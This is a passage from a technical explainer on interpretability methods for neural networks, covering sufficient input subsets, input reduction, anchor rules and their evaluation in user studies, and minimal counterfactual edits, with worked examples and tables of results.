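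In the DNA experiment, Carter and colleagues could compare the explanations with known patterns. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes, and a public database, JASPAR, lists the short patterns that many of them attach to. The researchers trained 422 networks, one per dataset, to predict whether a given factor would attach to a stretch of 101 DNA letters, then explained the sequences with the highest 10% of predictions. The SIS matched the known patterns significantly better than the other methods' sets did, although the search doesn't require the chosen letters to be adjacent.

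To learn about a whole network from many explanations, Carter and colleagues collected the sets for every test image of a handwritten digit that a network confidently classified as a 4, then grouped similar sets. The groups showed parts of a 4, such as a pair of parallel slanted strokes. They then trained a second network with a different design. The two networks had similar accuracy (99.1% and 98.3%), but most groups contained sets from only one of them. The first, a convolutional network (a design that detects local patterns), relied on connected strokes in a small part of the digit, while the second relied on pixels spread all over it. A set that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other. Networks trained on beer reviews also differed. General praise such as "delicious" was often enough for a convolutional network, while the LSTM contributed most of a group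 built around "complex aroma".

*Critiquing Protein Family Classification Models Using Sufficient Input Subsets* (2020) applied this method to networks that sort proteins into families. Researchers want to know whether these networks' predictions depend on biology or on quirks of the dataset. The networks' behaviour varied considerably with their design and even with their random starting weights.

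### Confident predictions from 5% of an image

In the DNA experiment, Carter and colleagues had reasoned that networks so accurate must reflect the real biological mechanism. The same four researchers later challenged that kind of inference for photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). They call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation does not necessarily show up as low accuracy on test images, because the meaningless patterns may occur in those images too.

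The first experiments used CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 1,024 pixels each and belong to ten classes. They tested three convolutional networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, with τ set at 0.99. The SISs looked like scattered dots and contained, on average, between 2.2% and 2.5% of an image's pixels, or about 25 pixels.

The original search was too slow for ImageNet photographs, since finding one set in an image of 299 by 299 pixels would take about four billion runs of the network. Batched Gradient SIS modifies BackSelect to use the gradient of the output with respect to the mask, which estimates in one calculation how much removing each pixel would change the output. It then masks 100 pixels at a time instead of one. Finding a set this way takes about 900 gradient calculations, and a batch of 32 images took one to two minutes. The sets are still sufficient, since FindSIS checks the output,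 but they may be larger than necessary. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network from the mid-2010s, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for a confidence of 0.9. In a picture of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in pictures of traffic lights they were in the sky.

Next, they kept the last 5% of pixels that BackSelect masked in each CIFAR-10 image, blanked out the others, and trained new networks on these images. The table gives accuracy on test images, in percent.

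| Network | Full images | Trained on full images, tested on 5% subsets | Trained and tested on 5% subsets | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the images, a task where guessing would be right 10% of the time. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, compared with about 94% for full images in an earlier test.

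The subsets did not transfer well between networks trained on full images. ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random initialization, 27.5% for VGG16 and 29.2% for ResNet20.

### A fault in the data, the model or the mask

Carter and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to the data. They argue that the benchmark photographs contain patterns that mean nothing to people but predict the class, and that networks learn these patterns because doing so raises accuracy. Their main evidence is that newly trained networks did well on 5% of the pixels, even when a network of another design had chosen those pixels.

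That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the choice of pixels can reveal the class the network predicted. BackSelect used the whole image, in both the training and test sets, to select the pixels that best supported that class. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class rather than the true one to avoid adding information about the true class to images the network had misclassified. But the network's predictions were correct more than 92% of the time, so pixel subsets that revealed them would be enough for high accuracy.

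The results suggest that this happened. ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on full images and 94.9% when trained on the 5% subsets that ResNet18 had selected, though removing 95% of each image should not make it easier to classify. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.5% when it was trained on ResNet20's subsets. In each case, the new network was about as accurate as the one that had selected its pixels. The same explanation would account for why the subsets were useless to networks trained on full images, which had no chance to learn how another network's selections related to the labels.

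The choice of pixels in a random subset cannot leak the class, yet networks trained on random subsets still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, so a few scattered pixels do carry a good deal of information about the class. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where Inception v3 reached 71.4% after training on the chosen 10% of pixels and 64.5% on a random 10%. Its top-5 accuracy was slightly higher with the random pixels, at 85.4% against 83.7%. This information is not necessarily spurious, because a random tenth of a large photograph still shows its colours and rough shapes, which are good evidence of the class.

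The poor transfer suggests that the mask is responsible. Hase and colleagues argue that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as the starting weights, which would explain why two copies of ResNet18 agreed on most full images but not on these subsets. The search also has many chances to find subsets whose scores depend on these factors, since there are more than $10^{80}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024.

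*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports a test of how far this freedom goes in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The test ran the gradient-based search on four random ImageNet photographs for each of five random labels, including "shovel" and "gibbon". In all 20 cases, the search found pixels that made the network predict the random label with more than 90% confidence. Such a set resembles an adversarial example, and its existence doesn't prove that the network used those pixels to classify the full image. The test went beyond the definition of SIS, which applies only to a class that the full image already supports. Still, if the search can find "evidence" for a gibbon in a photograph of something else, the evidence it finds for the right class is somewhat suspect too.

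The positions of the pixels need the same caution. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image, but only because of how the search broke ties. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the outputs moved them to the centre. On ImageNet, Inception v3's subsets clustered near the borders, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Those subsets came from Batched Gradient SIS, and on CIFAR-10 that method produced subsets near the edges where the original search had not. The network may well depend on backgrounds, but the method alone could have produced some of the clustering.

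The model is partly at fault, because it should not be 99% confident about an image that is almost entirely blank. Adjusting the networks' confidence to match their accuracy made the sets only a little larger for ResNet20 and ResNet18. For VGG16, the average rose to 8% of the image, but only 23 test images still reached the confidence threshold. Small sets were also linked to errors on intact photographs. Misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and lower confidence would normally mean larger sets.

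Carter and colleagues got somewhat better results by training networks with a random 20% of pixels missing and dropping pixels from the test images in the same way. The sets grew, and accuracy rose by 5 to 6 percentage points on blurred and otherwise corrupted images but fell by 1 to 3 points on ordinary ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks also made the sets larger. This would be expected if each network responds to its own accidental patterns, because a set must then contain enough evidence for all the networks at once.

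A different way of choosing what to keep gives much more sensible results. *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) trains a masking network to hide patches of an image while preserving a vision transformer's probabilities for all the classes, not just the top one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the unmasked patches covered the main object, with a clear boundary around it. Training the masking network on many images probably makes its masks less likely to exploit the oddities of a single one, and using patches instead of pixels leaves fewer possible masks. The more sensible appearance doesn't establish that these explanations are more faithful, but it suggests that the scattered dots are due in large part to the way SIS searches.

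### Sentences cut down to a word or two

Researchers had run into the same problem with text in 2018. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which deletes the least important word of a sentence, then the least important of those that remain, and so on for as long as the predicted label stays the same. The importance of a word is the confidence that the model loses without it,

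$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where *y* is the original prediction and $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word *i*. In practice they estimated this from gradients and explored up to five removals at each step. Input reduction resembles BackSelect, but it deletes words where SIS masks them, and it requires the same label where SIS requires a minimum output. It also stops at the first change, so it can miss a smaller set further on.

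They tested models on questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and the sentence pairs of SNLI. The average question or sentence shrank to about two words. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. With the shortened questions, people's scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on paragraphs and from 76.1% to 40.6% on pictures. When people chose between a reduced sentence and one with words removed at random, they were split almost evenly.

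Feng and colleagues show how such a reduction goes wrong. The search first removed "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The accompanying paragraph also described where another team practiced, so the question became ambiguous without that word, but the model's confidence barely changed. The model had not been trained to be less confident about unanswerable questions, so its confidence gave no sign that the search had removed an essential word.

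They traced the problem mainly to the model's overconfidence, and their remedy supports this. They trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading probability evenly over the answers when given a reduced sentence. Accuracy on normal sentences hardly changed. Reduced questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", which a person can more or less answer. Training on randomly shortened sentences had no such effect.

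Reduced sentences carried over between models much better than CIFAR-10 pixels. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a model of a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Part of the difference is that SNLI has three labels and CIFAR-10 has ten. A short sentence also has far fewer subsets to search, which leaves fewer chances to find one that works only because of a single model's peculiarities. But SNLI's data also have a known fault. The wording of the second sentence often gives away the label, so a model can do well without the first. Two models trained on the same giveaway words would agree about them, so the data are more to blame for the SNLI result than for the CIFAR-10 one.

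Removing words, here by deletion rather than masking, probably contributed too. In earlier experiments by Hase and colleagues, also on SNLI, small sets of words looked much less sufficient when masked copies were included in training.

Researchers have since used both methods on transformer language models. To find the causes of errors, *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to BERT models that classify the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. It repeats Feng and colleagues' warning that the method needs the model's confidence to be meaningful on unfamiliar input, which was not true of the 2018 models.

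In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested models that search for code, summarise it and detect duplicate bug reports, along with the general language models GPT, BERT and XLNet. They extracted the SIS from each input, trained models on these fragments alone, and compared them with models trained on complete inputs. GPT's results on eight language tasks stayed within about 10% of those from its other training runs. In one code search, the query "Read a text file line by line" was reduced to the fragments "red" and "lin". They concluded that the models rely on statistical quirks of the datasets and do not really understand the tasks.

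The leak in the CIFAR-10 experiment may affect this conclusion too. If a trained model selects the fragments, its selection can reveal its answer to the next model. Li and colleagues also hid 15%, 40% or 80% of the words at random, which avoids the leak. For Python code, CodeBERT, a version of BERT for programming languages, scored 0.82 with 80% hidden, compared with 0.86 with nothing hidden. But the paper's tables list these percentages as masking rates for pre-training, and BERT-style models normally learn by filling in hidden words. A model that still scores well after pre-training with more words hidden has not necessarily learned to ignore meaning.

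## Anchor rules

An anchor is a condition that other inputs can also meet, such as "the words 'not' and 'bad' are both present", whereas a sufficient input subset belongs to one input. People can therefore use an anchor to predict the model's output on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues judge explanations by whether they make such predictions possible. In their view, people understand a model if they can predict its output and are rarely wrong when they feel sure. Sarpong and Commey class anchors as a boundary case in their survey of additive attribution because rules don't assign scores to features.

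### Precision and coverage

An anchor for an input *x* depends on a distribution *D* of altered copies of *x*. A rule *A* is a list of conditions that are all true of *x*. In a table, a condition can fix a category ("married") or a range ("aged 29 to 37"). For a copy *z*, write $A(z) = 1$ if *z* meets every condition. The rule's precision is how often the prediction holds when the rule applies, and its coverage is how often the rule applies:

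$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[A(z) = 1\bigr].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class. Precision is the probabilistic sense of sufficiency again, with τ as the required level. The search looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough:

$$\max_A \; \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\bigl(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau\bigr) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

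The outer probability is needed because the precision of a rule on an arbitrary model can't be computed exactly, only estimated from samples. δ is the accepted chance of wrongly concluding that a rule's precision reaches τ. Ribeiro and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. Without the coverage term, a rule that listed every feature of *x* would be as good as any other.

In the 2018 paper, *D* generates text by replacing words with similar ones that have the same part of speech. For tables, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from real data, so coverage is roughly the share of people to whom the rule applies.

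Some of the paper's anchors exposed odd behaviour. A model that answers questions about photographs correctly replied "dog" when asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor for this answer was the word "What", and the model also replied "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" An anchor for a model that predicts reoffending consisted of being male, black and unmarried, having one to five earlier offences, and having committed a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

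### Growing a rule one condition at a time

An input with *n* possible conditions has $2^n$ possible rules, so the search builds one up in steps:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to everything.
2. Make one candidate for each remaining condition by adding it to the rule.
3. For each candidate, draw copies of the input that satisfy it, run the model on them, and estimate the precision.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest precision. Stop if it is confirmed to reach τ, and otherwise return to step 2.

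Most of the work is in step 3. Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would waste most of them on obviously poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play runs the model on one sampled copy. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes.

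They solve it with KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It keeps a confidence interval for the precision of each candidate. If the prediction held in a share $\hat p$ of *n* samples, the interval contains every value *q* for which

$$n\left[\hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right] \leq \beta.$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a true precision of *q* would fit the observed share. The limit β is larger when δ is smaller. In each round the algorithm samples from only two candidates, first the one with the highest estimate and second the one with the highest upper bound among the rest. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first's lower bound. The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at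 least 1 − δ.

In their 2016 workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used Hoeffding bounds, whose width does not depend on the estimated precision. KL intervals are much narrower when the estimate is near 0 or 1, which matters because anchors must have a precision near 1. Suppose that every sample agrees with the original prediction and that a 5% risk of error is acceptable. With a sample size fixed in advance, the KL bound confirms a precision of 0.95 after 59 samples, while the Hoeffding bound requires 600.

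A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a poor early choice, and it favours short rules without checking their coverage. The final version is a beam search, which keeps the best *B* candidates at every step and returns the confirmed anchor with the greatest coverage. It also discards any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor found so far, since extra conditions can't increase coverage. With *B* = 10 and ε = 0.1, each explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

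Ribeiro and colleagues note that the search always ends, because a rule that matches *x* exactly is a valid anchor. When conditions are ranges, however, even a rule with a condition on every feature may not be an anchor, since the model's prediction can change within a range. If no rule reaches τ, the search returns the best one it found, according to the documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes anchors.

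### The search on the example model

The example model outputs 1 if *c* is 1 or if *a* and *b* are both 1, and the input is *a* = *b* = *c* = 1. Let *D* keep each feature outside the rule at 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise set it to 0.

| Features in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 1 |
| *a* | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| *b* | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| *c* | 1 | 1/2 |
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 1/4 |

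With τ = 0.95, the empty rule fails, and the first candidates are {*a*}, {*b*} and {*c*}. Suppose that after 20 samples each, the prediction has held 20 times for {*c*} and 15 times for each of the others. With β = 3, the lower bound for {*c*} is 0.86 and the upper bound for its rivals is 0.93. The gap of 0.07 is within the tolerance of 0.1, so {*c*} is the leading candidate. Its lower bound is still below 0.95, so the search continues to sample from {*c*} alone and confirms it after about 59 samples. (KL-LUCB uses a larger β, because it checks its bounds repeatedly, and so needs more samples than this.)

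The anchor is {*c*}. The rule {*a*, *b*} is just as precise but covers less, so the search discards it untested. The SIS search returned both sets for this input. Someone who sees only the anchor learns that *c* is enough, but not that the model would have given the same output without it.

Lowering τ changes which anchor is best. At τ = 0.7, all three single features qualify with equal coverage, so {*a*} ties with {*c*}, even though *a* has no effect unless *b* is also 1. At τ = 0.6, the best anchor is the empty rule.

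A search that builds a rule from nothing can miss features that work only together, which is why the SIS search starts from the full input. Anchors partly avoid this problem because each feature outside the rule keeps its value half the time. If a model outputs 1 only when two particular words are present, the empty rule has a precision of 1/4 and adding either word raises it to 1/2, so the search can detect that both matter. This increase in precision shrinks as the number of required words grows. With four required words, the right first choice raises the precision only from 1/16 to 1/8. That increase is less than the tolerance of 0.1, so the algorithm's guarantee no longer rules out choosing an irrelevant word.

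### Whether anchors help people predict a model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For two datasets, on income and reoffending, each student looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten random new cases. They repeated this task after seeing one explanation and again after seeing a second. For two photographs, they predicted a model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Each student used anchors for one dataset and one photograph, and LIME for the other dataset and photograph. The instructions were to answer only if very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that were right, and the second is the percentage of cases the students answered.

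| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8; 79.6 | 68.3; 89.2 | 100.0; 43.1 |
| Reoffending | 83.1; 63.5 | 98.1; 55.4 | 97.8; 24.6 |
| First photograph | 61.5; 39.8 | 57.5; 71.5 | 93.0; 31.9 |
| Second photograph | 68.4; 30.8 | 76.3; 54.2 | 98.9; 27.3 |

After a second explanation, LIME overtook anchors for income, reaching 89.9% while anchors fell to 87.4%. For reoffending, anchors fell from 97.8% to 95.8% and LIME from 98.1% to 72.9%. Students answered faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds per prediction after one explanation, compared with 9 to 29 seconds for LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

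The high precision came with many unanswered cases. For income, multiplying the two numbers shows that students correctly predicted about 43% of all cases with an anchor, 44% with no explanation and 61% with LIME. So compared with no explanation, the anchor reduced wrong answers without adding right ones. That is useful when a wrong guess is worse than no guess, but it doesn't show that anchors teach people more about a model.

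Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the option of not answering because it favours very narrow explanations. They also chose cases where the model was right half the time, so people could not do well by guessing the true label. They tested 32 undergraduates on neural networks for movie reviews and for the income table. In one test, students predicted the model's output on new inputs, before and after studying explanations of other examples. In the other, they saw an input, the model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input.

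| Accuracy change, in points | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, both tests | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Income, both tests | +5.0 | +11.3 |
| New inputs, both datasets | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Edited inputs, both datasets | +5.7 | +5.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. The margins of error were 8 to 11 points, so anchors may have helped somewhat. Of the three other methods, only the one that compared each input with a similar training example had a significant effect, raising accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would get the edited input right.

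An anchor is a sufficient rule, so it does not show whether a feature was necessary for the prediction. Someone who wants to know what happens when the feature changes needs that information. For example, a model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". When an edit replaced that word with "teary" and changed a few others, the prediction became negative. The anchor did not help predict this change because it applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet".

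*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) later used a harder task. Its 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted whether a detector would label a text as written by a person or a machine. Few people know which features such a detector might use. Accuracy went from 69.4% to 69.9% with anchors and from 75.5% to 77.8% with SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, but neither change was significant. Accuracy fell significantly with LIME, from 74.1% to 64.4%, even though participants rated LIME the most useful of the three.

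The anchors in this study were weaker than those of 2018. With the usual settings, the search often failed to finish a document within an hour, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered τ to 0.75 and limited each candidate to 200 samples. Repeated runs on the same document gave quite different anchors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, anchors scored 0.16 and LIME 0.14.

In these studies, anchors had a clear advantage only when people could decline to answer. They seem better at showing when a person can safely predict a model's output than at helping with cases a rule doesn't cover.

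### What the software does to text

Many people who use anchors on text are not running the method described in the 2018 paper. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that the official software by default replaces words with the placeholder "UNK" instead of similar words. Each word outside the rule has a 1/2 chance of being replaced. The official release omits the published method of choosing similar words, though users can have a language model choose the substitutes. By default the software also looks for the shortest rule rather than the one with the greatest coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and there is often no collection of texts to calculate it on.

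An anchor's reported precision often reflects the model's behaviour on sentences in which about half the words are placeholders, so the problems of unfamiliar inputs apply to anchors as much as to SIS. Lopardo and colleagues analysed models based on word counts, which treat a placeholder the same as a missing word. They got similar results when a language model supplied the substitutes.

Even for these simple models, the random replacement has a strange effect on repeated words. Suppose a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is both words, as it should be. Now suppose that "very" occurs *m* times. Under the rule {"good"}, the prediction changes only if all *m* copies disappear, so the precision is

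$$1 - 2^{-m}.$$

With four copies of "very", the rule "good" has a precision of 0.938 and fails, but with five its precision is 0.969 and "good" alone is an anchor. In 100 runs of the official software, "very" was usually missing from the anchor once the review contained it five times, even though the model needs the word as much as before. A reader would reasonably conclude that the word doesn't matter, but it is missing because the sampling rarely removed every copy.

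For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues found that the words in an anchor were often those with the largest gradients, weighted by how rare each word is. They tested networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers on three sets of reviews and measured overlap as the number of words shared by the anchor and the top-ranked words, divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged between 0.45 and 0.76 and was usually higher for less confident predictions. Confident predictions tend to have many valid anchors, and the software picks one more or less at random, which may be partly why repeated runs disagree. Where the overlap is high, the anchor adds little to a ranked list of words beyond a cutoff.

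### Checking anchors by exact reasoning

For some kinds of model, a rule's precision can be calculated rather than estimated. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this for small neural networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. Such a network can be written as a logical formula. A program then approximately counts the inputs that satisfy both the formula and the rule, and finds the share of them that have the same prediction. The researchers checked anchors for 300 inputs from each of three tables used in the 2018 paper. The anchors software reported an average precision of about 0.99. The precision calculated by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 for income, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.13 for loans. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features,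 the gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied a stricter test to anchors for boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They used a logic solver to check whether any possible input satisfied the anchor but received a different prediction. If one did, they built an exact rule, one with no exceptions, by starting from all of the original input's features and removing those not needed to guarantee the prediction. They tried removing the anchor's features last, so the exact rule tends to keep some of them but can drop others.

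| Dataset (features) | Anchors with an exception | Average length of anchor | Average length of exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (12) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans (9) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (15) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS reoffending scores (11) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (21) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

In a small example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets these conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The exact rule was that the animal has no feathers, milk, fins or legs but does have a backbone and a tail.

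These results are weaker evidence against anchors than they seem. An anchor with τ = 0.95 allows exceptions, so a single exception doesn't refute it. The counts by Narodytska and colleagues do contradict the reported precision, but only under a different distribution, which gives every combination of feature values equal weight. The anchors software instead fills in the remaining values from real rows. A rule can hold for nearly all real people and still fail for many combinations that never occur. In the 2018 paper, the average precision of anchors on held-out rows from the same three tables ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across nine pairings of table and model.

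An anchor's precision therefore has to be stated for a specific distribution of inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, show that the average precision of anchors equals a general measure of how sufficient a set of explanations is, and that this measure depends on the inputs the model receives in use. In their example, an explanation of an animal classifier can leave out marsupials if the classifier is used in North America, but not if it is used in Australia. Likewise, an anchor computed on last year's loan applicants may be wrong about this year's.

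The distribution doesn't explain every failure, though. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) compares anchors with exact methods on decision trees, using real data and uniformly sampled data. The anchors were not both short and precise in either setting, and they often included features that the tree had not used for that input. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with exact precision would never include a word the model ignores, so the extra features probably come from estimates and shortcuts in the search. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tests anchors on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s. Their precision was often far below the target of 0.95 when a model of the data filled in the missing pixels.

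### Long rules, empty rules and conflicts

Anchors become long when the model is nearly undecided. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a married blue-collar worker earned more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to the record flipped the prediction, so the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race, sex, education and country. Such a rule covers hardly anyone else and shows little except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful here. The smallest edit that flips the prediction would be short.

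The empty anchor is at the other extreme, with a coverage of 1. An anchor is empty when the model nearly always makes the same prediction whatever the input, which is common when one class dominates the data. SIS returns nothing for such a default prediction, for the same reason.

Even ordinary anchors can cover very few cases. In the tests on held-out rows, average coverage ranged from 1.1% for the neural network that predicted reoffending to 28.6% for one of the loan models. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing people a set of anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible between them. For one reoffending model, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten chosen this way together covered about half.

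Showing several anchors raises the possibility that two of them apply to the same input and give opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely. If both rules have a precision of at least 0.95 under the same distribution, they can't conflict often. Every input that meets both is an exception to at least one of them, so

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B \text{ both apply}) \leq 0.05\,\bigl[\text{cov}(A) + \text{cov}(B)\bigr].$$

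This limits each pair of rules, but a validation set yields hundreds of anchors. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats the 2018 set-up on the same three tabular datasets, generates an anchor for every validation case, and finds conflicting rules for every dataset and model. Conflicts were usually rarest for random forests and most common for logistic regression. High precision in each rule doesn't prevent conflicts, so anyone who relies on a collection of anchors has to check for them.

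### Reusing earlier rules

The search may run the model thousands of times for one explanation, which takes a lot of computation when the model is a large language model. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces this computation by storing unfinished rules. As the usual search builds an anchor with τ = 0.95, the method saves the first version to reach 0.8. When a similar input arrives, it retrieves the stored rule and replaces each feature with the closest one in the new input. For example, "best" in a film review might become "nice" in a comment about a person. The search then starts from this adapted rule and adds conditions until the rule reaches 0.95.

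The speedup was largest for the slowest model. For Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, the average time to explain the predicted sentiment of a review fell from 513 seconds to 59, and the search used 87% fewer samples. For Gemma 2 2B, another small language model, the search was 4.6 times faster on film reviews and 2.9 times faster on news articles. For an image classifier and several smaller models, the search was about twice as fast.

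With Llama, the average anchor grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The extra conditions come from stored rules that don't quite fit the new input. The explanation can also depend on which inputs the software explained earlier, a drawback because the method's results already vary between runs. Both searches in this comparison used δ = 0.6, compared with 0.05 in the 2018 paper, so the guarantee that each rule reaches τ is much weaker.

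## Minimal counterfactual edits

Unlike a sufficient set or an anchor, a counterfactual edit flips the prediction, so it has to give new values for the features it changes. It solves a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{x' \in X} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x') = y'.$$

Here *x* is the original input, $x'$ is the edited one, and $y'$ is the class the edit should produce. The distance *d* measures the size of the edit. *X* is the set of permitted inputs, which can exclude edits such as making someone younger.

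With more than two classes, the minimal edit depends on the target class $y'$. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) give the example of a model that answers in a reading test that Ann will travel "by train". In the text, her hosts plan to meet her at the train station. Replacing the station with "your home on foot" changes the answer to "on foot", but changing it to "by car" would take a different edit.

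### Searching with gradients

There are far too many possible edits to try them all. Wachter and colleagues therefore turned the constraint into a penalty:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

In this version $y'$ is a target number, such as a risk score of 0.5. The first term grows as the output moves away from the target, the second grows with the size of the edit, and λ sets their relative importance. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input by gradient descent, the same kind of algorithm used to train networks. It then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

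λ has to rise because at any fixed value the search stops short. Suppose that $f(x) = x$, the input is 0, the target is 1, and *d* is the absolute change. The loss is then $\lambda(x'-1)^2 + x'$, which is smallest at

$$x' = 1 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

for any λ above 1/2. With λ = 1 the edited input is only 0.5, and with λ = 50 it is 0.99.

Gradient descent can also settle on an edit that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. In practice, a "minimal" edit is usually the smallest one that the search found.

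### Which edit is smallest

Suppose a lender's model approves people who earn at least £50,000, those who earn £40,000 with three years in their job, and those who earn £32,000 with nine years. It rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 with one year in the job. The table compares the three edits that only just lead to approval. Total change is the change in income, in thousands of pounds, plus the change in years. Scaled change divides each feature's change by a typical spread among applicants before adding them, using £10,000 for income and four years for time in the job.

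| Edit | Features changed | Total change | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to £50,000 | 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Income to £40,000, job to 3 years | 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Income to £32,000, job to 9 years | 2 | 10 | 2.2 |

A different edit is smallest under each measure. The total also depends on the units. If the lender records time in months, the totals become 20, 34 and 98, and the first edit becomes the smallest. Scaling by the spread removes this dependence, because the spread changes with the units.

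Wachter and colleagues suggest scaled change as a sensible default:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the median distance of people's values from the median value. A few extreme values hardly affect it. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged.

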